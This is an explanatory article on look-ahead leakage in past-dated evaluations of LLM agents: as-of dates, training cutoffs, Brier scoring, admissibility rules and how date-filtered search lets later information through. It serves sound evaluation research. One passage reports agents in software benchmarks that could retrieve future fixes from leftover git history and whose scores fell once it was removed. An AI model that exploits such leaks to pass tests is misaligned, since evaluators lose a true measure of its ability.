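# Look-Ahead Leakage in Tool-Using LLM Agents: What It Is and How to Measure It

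## Testing agents on past dates

Look-ahead leakage is a flaw in tests where an AI system must work as if it were a past date. An evaluator chooses this as-of date and gives the system a task, such as forecasting an election, valuing a company, or repairing a program, to complete using only information available by then. The test leaks if the system receives information that became available only later. The evaluator then can't tell from a good score alone whether the system reasoned well from limited evidence or came across the answer.

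The agents discussed here are built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. How information from after the test date can reach such an agent depends on where the agent gets its information.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools such as web search, a page reader or a database. Anthropic's guide *How tool use works* explains that the model first receives the task and a list of tools, with the form of input each one accepts. The model then writes a tool call, such as a request to search the web for "UK GDP second quarter". The software around the model, called the harness, runs the search and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from. The model then writes another tool call or a final answer. A run is one complete attempt at a task,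 including every tool call, every result and the final answer.

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, write the loop in three lines. At step k the agent is in a state sₖ, which holds the question and everything gathered so far:

- the model picks an action: aₖ ~ π(· | sₖ)
- the harness executes it and obtains a reply: oₖ = exec(aₖ)
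- the reply goes into the next state: sₖ₊₁ = u(sₖ, aₖ, oₖ)

The third line is the one that matters for leakage, because whatever a reply contains becomes part of the state from which the model picks all its later actions. A single stray sentence at step 3 can therefore affect steps 4 to 40. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) tested eight models on re-deriving the findings of biomedical papers, and the average run length ranged from 42 to 117 turns across models.

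Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent evaluation tests the model and the harness together. The same model may therefore leak with one search tool but not with another. Some harnesses also give the evaluator little chance to intervene. With Anthropic's built-in web search, the loop runs on the company's servers, and the model may search, read and search again before the evaluator's software receives anything.

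### Why evaluators go back in time

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is live evaluation, which means asking about something that has not happened yet and waiting for the outcome. No tool can return an outcome that nobody knows, but the results can take months. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) contains 287 questions whose deadlines fall between two days and six months after the forecast date, with a median of 62 days. A developer who changed one line of an agent's instructions and tested the change live on such questions would wait about two months for half of the results.

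Live results are also hard to compare, because agents tested in different months answer different questions. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the web itself changes between runs, so no one can repeat a live test exactly.

Retrospective evaluation uses questions whose outcomes are already known, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for them. The evaluator places the agent at a date before the outcome, scores the answer at once, and can reuse the questions for the next agent. Papers also call this backtesting, retrodiction or retrospective forecasting. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, still regard the live test as the gold standard and say researchers resort to backtesting because they need quick feedback. Some benchmarks use both methods. *Herculean* (2026), a set of financial tasks, combines a backtest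 on older company filings with a live period in August and September 2026.

In either case, the evaluator uses past dates to estimate how accurate the agent's forecasts will be in the future. *Fake Date Tests* (2026), a study of language models in macroeconomic forecasting, gives this as the main goal of measuring accuracy on past data. Leakage makes past accuracy an unreliable guide to future accuracy, because an agent forecasting next quarter's growth will not find a page that already contains the figure, as it could when tested on a past quarter.

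Event forecasting is the most obvious use, but several other fields set agents to work at past dates:

- **Equity research.** Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Investor's Last Exam*, give agents 86 assignments of the kind that analysts at investment funds do, each with its own as-of date.
- **Trading.** Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, lets agents manage a portfolio of five technology stocks through two past half-years.
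- **Biomedical research.** The 25 tasks of Li and colleagues come from papers first published between July and September 2026. The agent must find the public data and do the analysis, and the thing it must not find is the paper.
- **Scientific prediction.** *ForeSci* (2026) tests forward-looking judgment about AI research, again from a fixed date.
- **Software.** Here the as-of date is a point in a program's recorded history. *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (2026) freezes two code repositories at such a point and takes its tasks from changes that developers merged afterwards.

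In software tests, a leak can come from an ordinary programming tool. Git stores the full history of a project's code, and the test environments that *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) examined still held history from after the as-of date, including the fixes the agents were supposed to write. An agent could look up a fix with a standard command. After the testers deleted the later history, none of eight models did better, and the success rate of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 percentage points.

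### The as-of date and the training cutoff

A retrospective test involves two dates, and many papers call both "the cutoff". The as-of date is part of the task, and the agent may use only information that was available by then. The training cutoff is the date at which the model's training data ends. An evaluator can choose any as-of date, but the training cutoff is fixed for a given model.

One of the questions from Wang and colleagues shows how the two interact. It has an as-of date of 1 July 2026 and asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The quarter is already over on that date, but the Office for National Statistics publishes its estimate only on 13 August. Three models with different training cutoffs would stand in three different positions:

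```
             as-of date             outcome
             1 July 2026            13 August 2026
                 |                      |
-----------------+----------------------+--------------> time
                 |                      |
Case 1:  X       |                      |
Case 2:          |          X           |
Case 3:          |                      |       X

X = training cutoff of the model under test
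```

In case 1 the training data ends before the as-of date, so later information can reach the model only through its tools. In case 2 the model cannot have learned the growth figure, but it may have learned from some weeks of July news that a forecaster on 1 July did not have. In case 3 the published figure may be in the training data, and the model may recall it. This is memory leakage, as opposed to tool leakage, and no filter on a search tool can stop it.

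A common remedy is to test a model only on questions that opened after its training cutoff. When Chi and colleagues applied this filter, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without tools fell from 69.2% to 52.7%. Some of the gap may exist because the dropped questions were easier, but it is large enough to make a mediocre forecaster look capable.

The remedy needs a reliable training cutoff, and those are scarce. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers' published dates are a guideline more than a guarantee. Researchers can also disagree about whether a developer has published a date. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Li and colleagues list December 2025 as the developer's date, while Wang and colleagues, writing in the same month, found no stated date and estimated early 2026. The remedy also stops working for a given question once models are trained on later data. Claude Opus 5.5 has a stated training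 cutoff of June 2026, just before the as-of date of the growth question. A successor trained on data through the autumn would fall into case 3, and the question would not test it fairly.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting questions usually ask for a probability, and the usual measure is the Brier score: the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 70% and an event that happened, the calculation is

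(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

If the event had not happened, the same 70% forecast would have scored (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The evaluator averages the scores over all questions, and a lower average is better. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25, so 0.25 is a convenient baseline for showing no skill.

The score has a property that bears directly on leakage. Suppose an event has a true chance q of happening, given everything anyone could know at the as-of date, and the agent forecasts p. Its expected score is then

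q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero when p equals q, so an agent does best by reporting its honest belief. The second term does not depend on the agent. If q is 0.7, it is 0.21, and no forecaster who doesn't know the outcome can expect to score below that. An agent that has read the outcome is no longer guessing, so its score can fall to zero.

The best agent that Wang and colleagues tested on the full question set scored 58.4 on their index, which converts to a Brier score of about 0.17. Without leaked answers, that agent was therefore about 0.08 better than a coin-toss forecaster. A modest number of leaked answers could produce an improvement of the same size.

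### One question from start to finish

The example question, about an invented city, is "Will Northport's new tram line carry paying passengers by 30 September 2025?" Its as-of date is 1 June 2025. An evaluator runs the test in December 2026, knowing that the line opened on 14 November 2025, so the correct answer is no and the outcome counts as 0.

The agent receives the question, the date and two tools, one for search and one for reading pages. Its first tool call searches for the opening date and returns an April 2025 news article in which the city council promises an August opening. Its second call opens a May article, which reports that the signalling tests are running six weeks behind. A six-week delay would move the opening to around the deadline. An agent that stopped here might reasonably answer 40% and score (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16.

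The signalling tests look decisive, so the agent makes a third call and searches for them by name. The results include the tram operator's project page, which went online in 2023 and still carries that date, so a search tool that filters by date lets it through. But the operator has kept updating the page, and its second paragraph now begins "Since opening on 14 November 2025". The agent answers 1% and scores 0.0001.

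The agent was forecasting until the third call, after which it was looking up the answer. Its final text might not show this change, because the agent could still cite the signalling delays, which would be a good reason. A reader would need the record of the third reply to see what happened.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, a question dated 17 January 2026 about a football match between Coventry and Leicester. An ordinary web search made after the match returned a result with the final score in its title, along with an interview from two days later.

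### What finance already knew, and what agents change

Investors faced this problem long before language models existed. They backtest a trading rule by running it on past prices to see what it would have earned. The test has look-ahead bias if it uses information that a trader could not have had at the time. Benhenda defines the bias in essentially the same way for language models in finance, and adds that the backtest's profits disappear in real trading. The source of the error can be hard to spot. Paleka and colleagues note that the energy company Enron drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original figures. A test of how a rule would have traded in 1999 could therefore use earnings figures that were not published until 2002.

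In a conventional backtest, though, someone can in principle find such errors before the test begins, because the inputs are a table in which each column has a source and a publication date. *OpenPM* (2026), a portfolio-management benchmark, applies the same approach to agents. It labels every field of data with the time it became available and withholds the field until then.

An agent with a search tool writes its own queries and bases later ones on earlier results, so the list of its inputs does not exist until the run is over. Two agents given the same question will read different pages. Wang and colleagues screened every web page that their agents' searches returned, and on the same questions the count ranged from 8,983 pages for Claude Opus 5.5 to 71,452 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Restricting a search by date can also fail to keep out later information. In one of the equity-research tasks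 of Jiang and colleagues, an agent on the open web added "before: 2026-03-24" to its query about the carmaker Tesla, but the search returned a source dated 2 July with delivery figures for the quarter that had just ended.

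## What counts as information from after the as-of date

The Tesla source was easy to judge because it was dated 2 July and the test's as-of date was 24 March. Many search results are harder to judge because they mention several dates or none, or have changed since they first appeared. An evaluator counting leaks needs a rule for these cases too.

### The admissible set

Ye (2026), in *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, writes the rule as a set. For an as-of date t, the agent may use

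Eₜ = { e : available(e) ≤ t }

where e is a piece of evidence and available(e) is its availability time, the moment at which someone could first have read it. Eₜ is the admissible set. Look-ahead leakage occurs when anything outside this set reaches the agent, whether in a tool's reply or from the model's memory.

Evidence also has a reference time, the moment or period it describes, which can fall on the opposite side of the as-of date from its publication. In the British growth question, the second quarter was over by 1 July, but its growth figure was inadmissible because it had not yet been published. An agent working as of 1 June may read the Northport council's promise about an August opening because the council made it in April 2025.

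| | Available by the as-of date | Available only later |
|---|---|---|
| **Describes an earlier period** | Last year's annual report | The first growth estimate for a quarter that has just ended |
| **Describes a later period** | A timetable or a forecast | A report of the outcome |

Everything in the left column is admissible and everything in the right column leaks, regardless of row. This is because the test is meant to recreate what a person could have known on the as-of date, and nobody could look up the growth figure on 1 July. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, states the general rule that a decision at time t may not use a datum about t − 1 that becomes knowable only at t + 5.

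Information counts as coming from after the as-of date if it became public after that date, even if it existed earlier. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) defines later information as anything that "did not exist or was not public knowledge" before the as-of date. If a jury reaches its verdict on Monday and the court announces it on Wednesday, the verdict is still a fair forecasting target on Tuesday.

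Database researchers have long distinguished valid time (when a fact holds) from transaction time (when someone recorded it). Evaluators who confuse the two can both miss real leaks and flag harmless pages. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a language model checked search results for leaks. For a question with an as-of date in March 2025, it flagged a page about June weather because June came after March, although the page described the typical June climate, not the weather in a particular year.

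The opposite mistake is to treat later information as if it were already available. In *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, Alfalah (2026) studied an archive of weather-based forecasts that electricity traders use. The archive labels each forecast with the time the weather model started running, but traders receive the forecast hours later. A researcher who selects the latest forecast labeled with a time before an auction closed will therefore often get one that no trader had yet. For six of the ten weather-model configurations, this happened on more than 99% of days at one of the two auctions studied.

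### Hard cases

A restated company figure counts as later information if the company published the restatement after the as-of date. Suppose a company reports 2024 revenue of $10.0 billion in February 2025 and corrects it to $9.2 billion in November. An agent working as of June 2025 should use the $10.0 billion figure, even though it is wrong, because it was the one available then. Using the $9.2 billion figure would be leakage. Both figures describe 2024, so reference time is not enough to determine which one is admissible.

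A database can support this only if it keeps both the original and revised figures, which economists call vintages. If it has overwritten the original, as many databases did with Enron's earnings, the evaluator can only leave the figure out or choose a later as-of date. Alfalah faced this problem with forecasts that kept changing after publication while the archive stored only their final values. The safe rule was to use a forecast only if its values had stopped changing before the auction closed, though this excludes some forecasts that traders could have used.

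When an event is scheduled before the as-of date but held after it, an agent may use the schedule as it stood on that date, but not the result. For example, if a league announced in May that two teams would play on 20 June, an agent working as of 1 June may use that fixture. If the league then announced on 10 June that the match had moved to 27 June, the current fixture list would leak the new date even if it showed no score.

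Some leakage filters are stricter than this. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing forecasters on past events, instructed its filter to drop any search result that mentions an event scheduled for after the as-of date or speculates about that period. In the audit of the remaining results, only reports of events that had already happened after that date counted as leaks, while schedules and predictions were allowed. The number of results such a filter removes is therefore a poor estimate of how many contained leaks.

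**A forecast published before the as-of date about a later period** is admissible, whether it turns out right or wrong, because it contains only what its author knew when writing it. One question that Ma and colleagues used was about the finalists of the 2026 Champions League, with an as-of date of 6 May. An agent relied on a forecast from the sports-data company Opta, which favoured Arsenal and Bayern Munich, and named those two teams. The actual finalists were Arsenal and Paris Saint-Germain. A forecast published on 7 May would have leaked, even if its author did not know the answer, because it could draw on one more day of news.

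**A page first published before the as-of date may have been edited after it.** The version that existed on the as-of date is admissible. The edited version leaks if the edits added information from after that date. El Lahib and colleagues used Google's date filter to search for a question about North Korean missile launches that had an as-of date of 11 November 2021. The search returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017, but its maintainers had since added launches up to 2023.

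A page like this has no single availability time, because each statement on it has its own. The page as a whole is available only once its latest part is:

available(page) = max( available(s₁), …, available(sₙ) )

where s₁ to sₙ are the statements on the page. The same goes for anything computed from several records. An average over a whole year contains December's data even if someone has labelled it "January". *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a study that predicts students' results from their activity in online courses, therefore requires researchers to remove later records before they compute any averages. Removing them afterwards is too late, because their values are already part of the result. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) describes a related trap in a benchmark for predictions about networks. A label there summarises a period but carries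 the date on which the period starts, although nobody could know its value until the period ended.

Excluding an edited page doesn't fully recreate the information available on the as-of date either. Paleka and colleagues point out that the original version may have contained claims that later proved wrong and would have misled a forecaster. An agent that never sees those claims has an easier task than a forecaster had at the time.

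**A record stamped with a day but no hour** became available at some unknown moment during that day. If the as-of time falls within the same day, for example at the close of the stock market, the evaluator should assume the latest possible moment and leave the record out. Ye does this with company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, admitting only those from before the as-of date. If the as-of date instead runs to midnight, as it does for Ma and colleagues, a record from the same day is admissible.

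A question about the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix had an as-of date of 7 June and a recorded resolution date of 8 June, but a news report dated 7 June already named the top three drivers. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex found the report at one setting and answered correctly in all three runs. At another setting, it answered without searching and got none of the drivers right. Nothing leaked under the definition, because the report was available by the end of 7 June, but the question was flawed because its answer was already public.

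Even an exact hour can mislead if the time zone is wrong. Britain's day-ahead electricity auction closes at 09:50 local time, which is 09:50 UTC in winter and 08:50 UTC in summer. Forecasts based on the 06:00 run of the main American weather model typically appear at about 09:36 UTC, just in time for the auction in winter but too late in summer. When Alfalah selected the latest forecast by its issue time, that forecast was not yet available on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days.

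**A complete later list that omits an event** can leak the answer even though no sentence in it states the answer. El Lahib and colleagues used a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, with an as-of date of 7 October 2021. Their search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025, which contained no war. A reader can infer that none had happened, because a thorough timeline would have included it. The absence of a war from the list as of 2025 is the later information. The inference is stronger when the list is more complete, and El Lahib and colleagues never give such omissions the top score on their severity scale.

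### Access and influence

A rule that checks one statement at a time handles the timeline poorly, because the leak lies in what the timeline omits. Search rankings can cause a similar problem. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although the institute became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if every page was written before the cutoff, the selection could still reflect later events.

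Fonseca's definition covers both cases. It comes from computer security, where a program satisfies non-interference if changing a secret input never changes what an outsider can observe. Fonseca treats the future as the secret and the decision as the thing observed. Take two possible worlds, I and I′, in which everything available by time t is identical and everything later may differ. Fonseca writes this as I ≈ₜ I′. A pipeline, meaning all the steps that lead from stored data to a decision, is free of look-ahead if

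decisionₜ(I) = decisionₜ(I′) for every t and every pair I ≈ₜ I′

In the Northport example, the two worlds are identical up to 1 June. In the real one, the tram line opened on 14 November 2025. In the other, it opened on 20 September, in time for the deadline. An agent that reads the operator's current project page answers 1% in the real world and perhaps 99% in the other, so it fails the test. An agent that sees only the April and May articles answers 40% in both and passes. The CNN timeline also fails, because it would have had another entry in a world with a war.

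Fonseca assumes that each step always gives the same output for the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same input. To apply the test to an agent, an evaluator would have to fix the randomness or compare many runs in each world.

Fonseca's definition, non-interference, also differs from the admissible set because it concerns what changed the agent's decision rather than what reached the agent. For example, if an agent reads the opening date but answers 40% in every possible world, later information reached it without affecting its answer.

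Researchers use the word "leakage" for both:

- El Lahib and colleagues label the web pages that a search returns, whatever a forecaster later does with them.
- *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) measures, in one of its tests, the share of claims in a model's answer that rely on later information.
- *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) measures how far leaked knowledge makes a model's error look smaller than it would be with legitimate information alone.

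Here, look-ahead leakage means that information from after the as-of date entered the agent's context, whether or not it influenced the agent. This is called access or exposure, and an evaluator can check for it in the record of a run. Influence is harder to establish because the evaluator has to work out what the agent would have done without the information, and the signs can be easy to miss. Ye gave agents the true future revenue of one of two companies and asked which would grow faster. The agents' searches hardly changed, and the differences were small enough to be chance, but their final choices shifted towards the company whose revenue they had been given. Access is also the stricter standard, since it counts leaks that did no harm. A leakage rate based on access still depends on which items and calls the evaluator counts.

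### What a checker can prove

Fonseca proves that no software can determine, before any test and for every possible pipeline, whether the pipeline is free of look-ahead. The obstacle is any rule that makes the availability of one piece of data depend on the value of another, such as "treat this figure as available two days earlier if sales exceed a million".

The proof builds a pipeline around an arbitrary computer program. Each day the pipeline runs one more step of the program while holding back a piece of data from the future. If the program ever stops, the pipeline relabels that data as available and uses it in its decision. The pipeline therefore leaks if and only if the program stops. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem), so none can tell whether an arbitrary pipeline leaks.

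Testing can prove that a pipeline leaks, but it cannot prove in general that a pipeline doesn't. If the program stops, anyone who keeps running the pipeline will eventually catch the leak, but a program that has not stopped after a million steps might still stop at the next one.

Most real pipelines have no need for such rules. A filing date, a publication schedule or the close of a trading day fixes when data becomes available, whatever the data turns out to contain. For pipelines of this kind, Fonseca proves that a checker can give a guarantee, and that the checking time grows only in proportion to the length of the pipeline as long as the availability rules stay simple. The checker works out, for each intermediate result, the latest availability time of anything that could have gone into it:

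- For a stored piece of data, this is its own availability time.
- For a result computed from several inputs, it is the latest time among them.
- For a database read "as it stood at time A", it is A.
- If a step gives data a new date label, the time stays the same.

Fonseca's checker accepts a decision made at time t only if the availability time it computes is no later than t. Suppose a pipeline for the British growth question combines a business survey published on 20 June with the official growth figure, which a developer has mislabelled "30 June" because the quarter ended then. A check that looked only at labels would accept this pipeline for a decision on 1 July. Fonseca's checker keeps the figure's real availability time, 13 August, despite the relabelling, and so rejects the pipeline.

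Fonseca compared the checker with two existing kinds of test on 53 small pipelines, 33 with a planted leak and 20 without. A two-run detector picks some dates, reruns the pipeline with the data after those dates altered, and reports a leak if the output changes. A tiling detector runs the pipeline on differently shifted windows of data and reports a leak if the outputs differ.

| Method | Leaks missed (of 33) | Clean pipelines rejected (of 20) |
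|---|---:|---:|
| Fonseca's checker | 0 | 15 |
| Two-run detector | 18 | 0 |
| Tiling detector | 33 | 0 |

The two-run detector missed leaks that occurred between the dates it sampled. It also missed leaks where the altered data did not change the output, for example because a figure stayed on the same side of a threshold. Fonseca designed the leaks to be difficult for such detectors, so the results show that detectors can miss leaks in these ways, but not how often they miss real ones.

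The checker's 15 false alarms have a different cause. It does not analyze calculations, so it rejects a pipeline that subtracts a future figure from itself, even though the result is always zero. In effect, it guarantees that later information has no influence by rejecting any access that could affect the result. For an evaluator, false alarms are usually better than missed leaks, because a developer can inspect a false alarm but has no reason to look for an unreported leak.

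Fonseca also tried the checker on nine pipelines based on real market data. It accepted all four clean ones and rejected all five that leaked. A separate two-run test confirmed four of the five leaks but missed one involving weekly data releases, because none of the dates it sampled exposed the problem.

For language-model agents, the guarantee leaves two large gaps. The checker certifies the pipeline but cannot inspect the model's weights, so it does not protect against memory leakage. It also accepts the availability times it is given without verifying them. El Lahib and colleagues found a page that listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. The checker would pass that page if it were dated 2020. The guarantee is therefore most useful for databases that record when each entry arrived, and much less useful for the open web.

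### Problems that resemble look-ahead leakage

AI developers often use "contamination" for cases where a test's questions were in a model's training data and the model may have memorised the answers. This can happen even with tests unrelated to dates, such as a set of algebra problems. Memory leakage can also occur without contamination. For example, a model may have learned who won an election from ordinary news reports, even if the forecasting question about it was never in the training data.

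**Benchmark answers found during search.** An agent that searches the web can find a test question together with its answer. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a study by the data company Scale AI, tested agents on three common benchmarks. For about 3% of questions, the agents found the answers on HuggingFace, a site where researchers share datasets. After the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found the problem in all six medical benchmarks they tested and estimate that it raised scores by up to 4%.

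Finding an answer key is a different problem from finding information from after the as-of date. An exam question about a drug has no as-of date, so an agent may learn the answer from any textbook, old or new, but it must not find the answer key. If someone publishes a set of past forecasting questions with their outcomes after the as-of date, an agent that finds it gets both an answer key and later information. Material from before the as-of date can also spoil a test, but without leaking later information. Paleka and colleagues mention a question about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad on which people had been betting, and explaining their reasoning, since May 2023. An agent working as of 2024 could copy the odds from that time. The question would then be a poor test of the agent's own judgment, but nothing would have leaked from the future, because the odds were already available.

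**Outdated knowledge** is the reverse problem, in which a model lacks information its user wants, such as the result of last month's election. Developers publish training cutoffs mainly to warn users about this, as Paleka and colleagues note. In a retrospective test, the missing information is useful because the model cannot recall an outcome it never learned.

**Privacy leaks** depend on who receives information, while look-ahead leakage depends on when the information became available. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), customer-service agents in a simulated shop looked up a customer, got another customer's record first, and disclosed that person's data. This would be a privacy leak even if the record were years old, because the recipient had no right to see it.

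## How dated tools still return later information

Evaluators usually try to keep later information out by limiting the agent's searches to pages from before the as-of date. On Google, for example, they can add "before:2021-11-11" to a query to request pages that Google dates before 11 November 2021. The limit uses only one date per page, so the search can return a page that has since been updated with later information.

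### What a date filter checks

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, write date-filtered search as a formula. At some later time T, an evaluator sends queries Q to a search engine S. The engine searches W_T, the web as it stands at T, and the filter keeps each result d whose date is no later than the as-of date t:

filtered results = { d ∈ S(Q, W_T) : date(d) ≤ t }

The agent should instead receive what the same search would have returned at the time:

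historical results = S(Q, W_t)

The filter tests only date(d), so later information can still affect the results in three ways. W_T contains today's version of each page, which may have changed since t. The search engine S only estimates date(d), and the estimate may be wrong or missing. S has also changed since t, and it now chooses and orders pages using years of evidence about what people find important.

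Even a careful estimate of that date can't solve the problem, because different parts of an edited page may have become available at different times. Chai and colleagues explain that search engines still give each web address one date, which they estimate from some combination of when the page was created, when they first indexed it and the dates in its text.

### How often filters fail

El Lahib and colleagues measured the problem on 393 past questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers ran them on Google with the date limit set to the day the question opened. They repeated the searches on DuckDuckGo and got usable results for 389 of the questions. They fetched 38,879 pages through Google and 34,454 through DuckDuckGo, roughly 90 to 100 per question on each search engine.

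An LLM judge, whose scores mostly agreed with those of human readers, then read each page alongside the question and its answer. It scored each page from 0 to 4 by how much the page's later information would help a forecaster. The judge's instructions illustrate the scale with an invented question, "Will X and Y countries ratify treaty Z by 2024?", and an as-of date in January 2021. The last two columns show the share of real questions with at least one page at that score or higher.

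| Score | Later information on the page | Example | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | None, or irrelevant | A 2024 copyright line | – | – |
| 1 | On the topic, but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | A weak hint | X joined a related initiative in 2023 | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | A major signal | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
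| 4 | The answer itself | The official registry shows that Y is not eligible to ratify | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Later information appeared on 33.2% of the pages returned by Google and 34.5% of those returned by DuckDuckGo. These counts can include harmless details such as a copyright line, so the figures for scores 3 and 4 matter more. For about half of the questions, a search with the correct date limit returned a page that revealed the answer. A language model had a Brier score of 0.11 when it forecast from pages scored 3 or 4, compared with 0.24 when it used pages without later information.

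These are the questions on which an agent could have found the answer, though it might not have done so every time, because an agent might not open every page that a search returns. The number of pages is realistic, since the agents' searches returned about 130 pages per question on average in Wang and colleagues' tests with web search alone. The audit may also have missed some leaks, because the judge saw only selected passages of very long pages.

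Leaks were more common for older as-of dates:

| Year of the as-of date | Google pages with later information | DuckDuckGo pages with later information |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| 2022 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| 2023 | 34.5% | 31.4% |
| 2025 | 26.6% | 27.7% |

The dataset had no questions from 2024. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that older pages have had more time to pick up later information. More than half of the Google pages came from searches for 2025 questions, so the overall figure of 33.2% understates the problem for agents tested on 2021 or 2022 questions.

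Despite the decline, newer evidence shows that evaluators can't avoid leaks by choosing recent as-of dates. Tao and colleagues collected questions that opened in mid-September 2026 and were due to close within two weeks. After the outcomes were known, they repeated two searches for each of 60 questions, using three search services that developers commonly connect to agents. They ran each search with and without the service's date filter.

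| Service | Results with later information: unfiltered | Filtered | Questions with the outcome all but stated: unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tavily | 42% | 18% | 87% | 60% |
| Exa | 31% | 27% | 90% | 92% |
| Serper | 32% | 17% | 73% | 43% |

As a check, an LLM judge also assessed search results that the researchers had saved while the questions were still open. It flagged 3% of those results and 10% of the questions, mostly because the information was already public or because the judge made a mistake. The true rates are therefore probably a little lower than those in the table, but the filters clearly let a lot of later information through within weeks of the as-of date. The question mix also matters, because 44 of the 60 questions were about sports and culture, where a final score can appear on many pages within hours. The answer to a question about a treaty would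 probably leak more slowly.

### Edited pages, boxes, wrong dates and omissions

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways later information gets past the filter. They give an example of each but do not count how often each occurs.

The simplest cause is that someone edits an old page, as with the North Korean missile database mentioned earlier. Northport's tram operator did this when it added the opening date to its 2023 project page. Sports sites do it routinely. Tao and colleagues give the example of a site that replaces a match preview with the result but keeps the original date.

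A page can also leak later information when nobody has edited its article. For the same missile question, which asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024, Google returned a 2016 article whose main text contained nothing from after the as-of date. However, a box of related articles beside it included an entry about a launch in December 2023. Websites often fill such boxes with current material, and Paleka and colleagues list comments and advertisements as other sources of leakage. An evaluator who checks only the article will miss the leak, but rejecting the whole page would discard a legitimate article.

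Some pages carry the wrong date. The page described earlier that listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland's entry into NATO was a tracker of 2020 US election candidates from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. It revealed the answer to a question about whether another state would join NATO before 2024. Such errors also defeat a common second check, in which the evaluator's software reads the date from the page itself instead of trusting the search engine. In a similar case, Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

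Specialist databases have wrong dates too. Li and colleagues found that when a literature database had no month and day for a paper, it could return 1 January as the publication date. A paper published in September 2026 would then pass a filter with a cutoff as early as 2 January 2026.

Only 36.8% of the documents that Tao and colleagues collected had a date, so an evaluator has to choose between dropping most pages and admitting pages of unknown age. Exa's filter removes every result that Exa dates after the limit, but it lets through undated results, which make up 61% of the total. This may explain why the filter did so little in the table above. Of the results that Serper's filter returned, 12% carried dates after the limit. Tavily attaches no dates to its results, so nobody outside the company can check how its filter works.

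The fourth way is by omission, when the absence of an event from a later page can be used to infer that it did not happen. For example, the CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran listed no war, and it passed a filter set to October 2021 even though its address includes "2025/06". The judge never gave an omission more than a 3, so the 41% and 55% of questions with a revealed answer exclude questions where the answer could only be inferred from what a page left out.

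### Old pages chosen by today's search engine

Even if an evaluator could delete every page that contains later information, the remaining results would still differ from what a person would have seen on the as-of date, because today's search engine selected them. Paleka and colleagues point out that someone who asks Google for results from 2022 does not get the search algorithm of 2022. Pages that later events made important may therefore rank higher than they did at the time.

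The "wuhan" search described earlier is one of several examples they give:

- A search for "jan 6", limited to before 2020, ranked an explanation of the US Electoral College second. Few people would have connected the two before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
- A search for "October 7", limited to before 2022, brought up articles about conflict in the Middle East, although Hamas's attack on Israel took place on that date in 2023.
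- A search for "Yamal", limited to the first half of 2022, had a Barcelona fan forum in its top five results. The fans were discussing Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old whom few others had heard of and now a famous footballer.

For comparison, the researchers searched for "June 18" with the same date limit as "October 7". The results did not mention the Battle of Waterloo, fought on that day in 1815, so the search engine does not seem to link every date with its battles. But these are individual searches, and nobody can rerun Google as it was in 2019 to see what it would have returned. Paleka and colleagues therefore present ranking bias as a strong hypothesis. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays the news to agents one day at a time, adds some support. Its developers tried Brave Search's date filter and report that later information came through both edited articles and the ranking.

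One likely cause is that people link to and click on pages once events have made them interesting. Another is the embedding model that many search tools use, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. If the model's training data includes the news of 2021, it may give "January 6" and "Capitol" similar numbers, and a search for the date will then favour old pages about the Capitol. For this reason, the search tool in *FutureSim* uses an embedding model that finished training in mid-2025.

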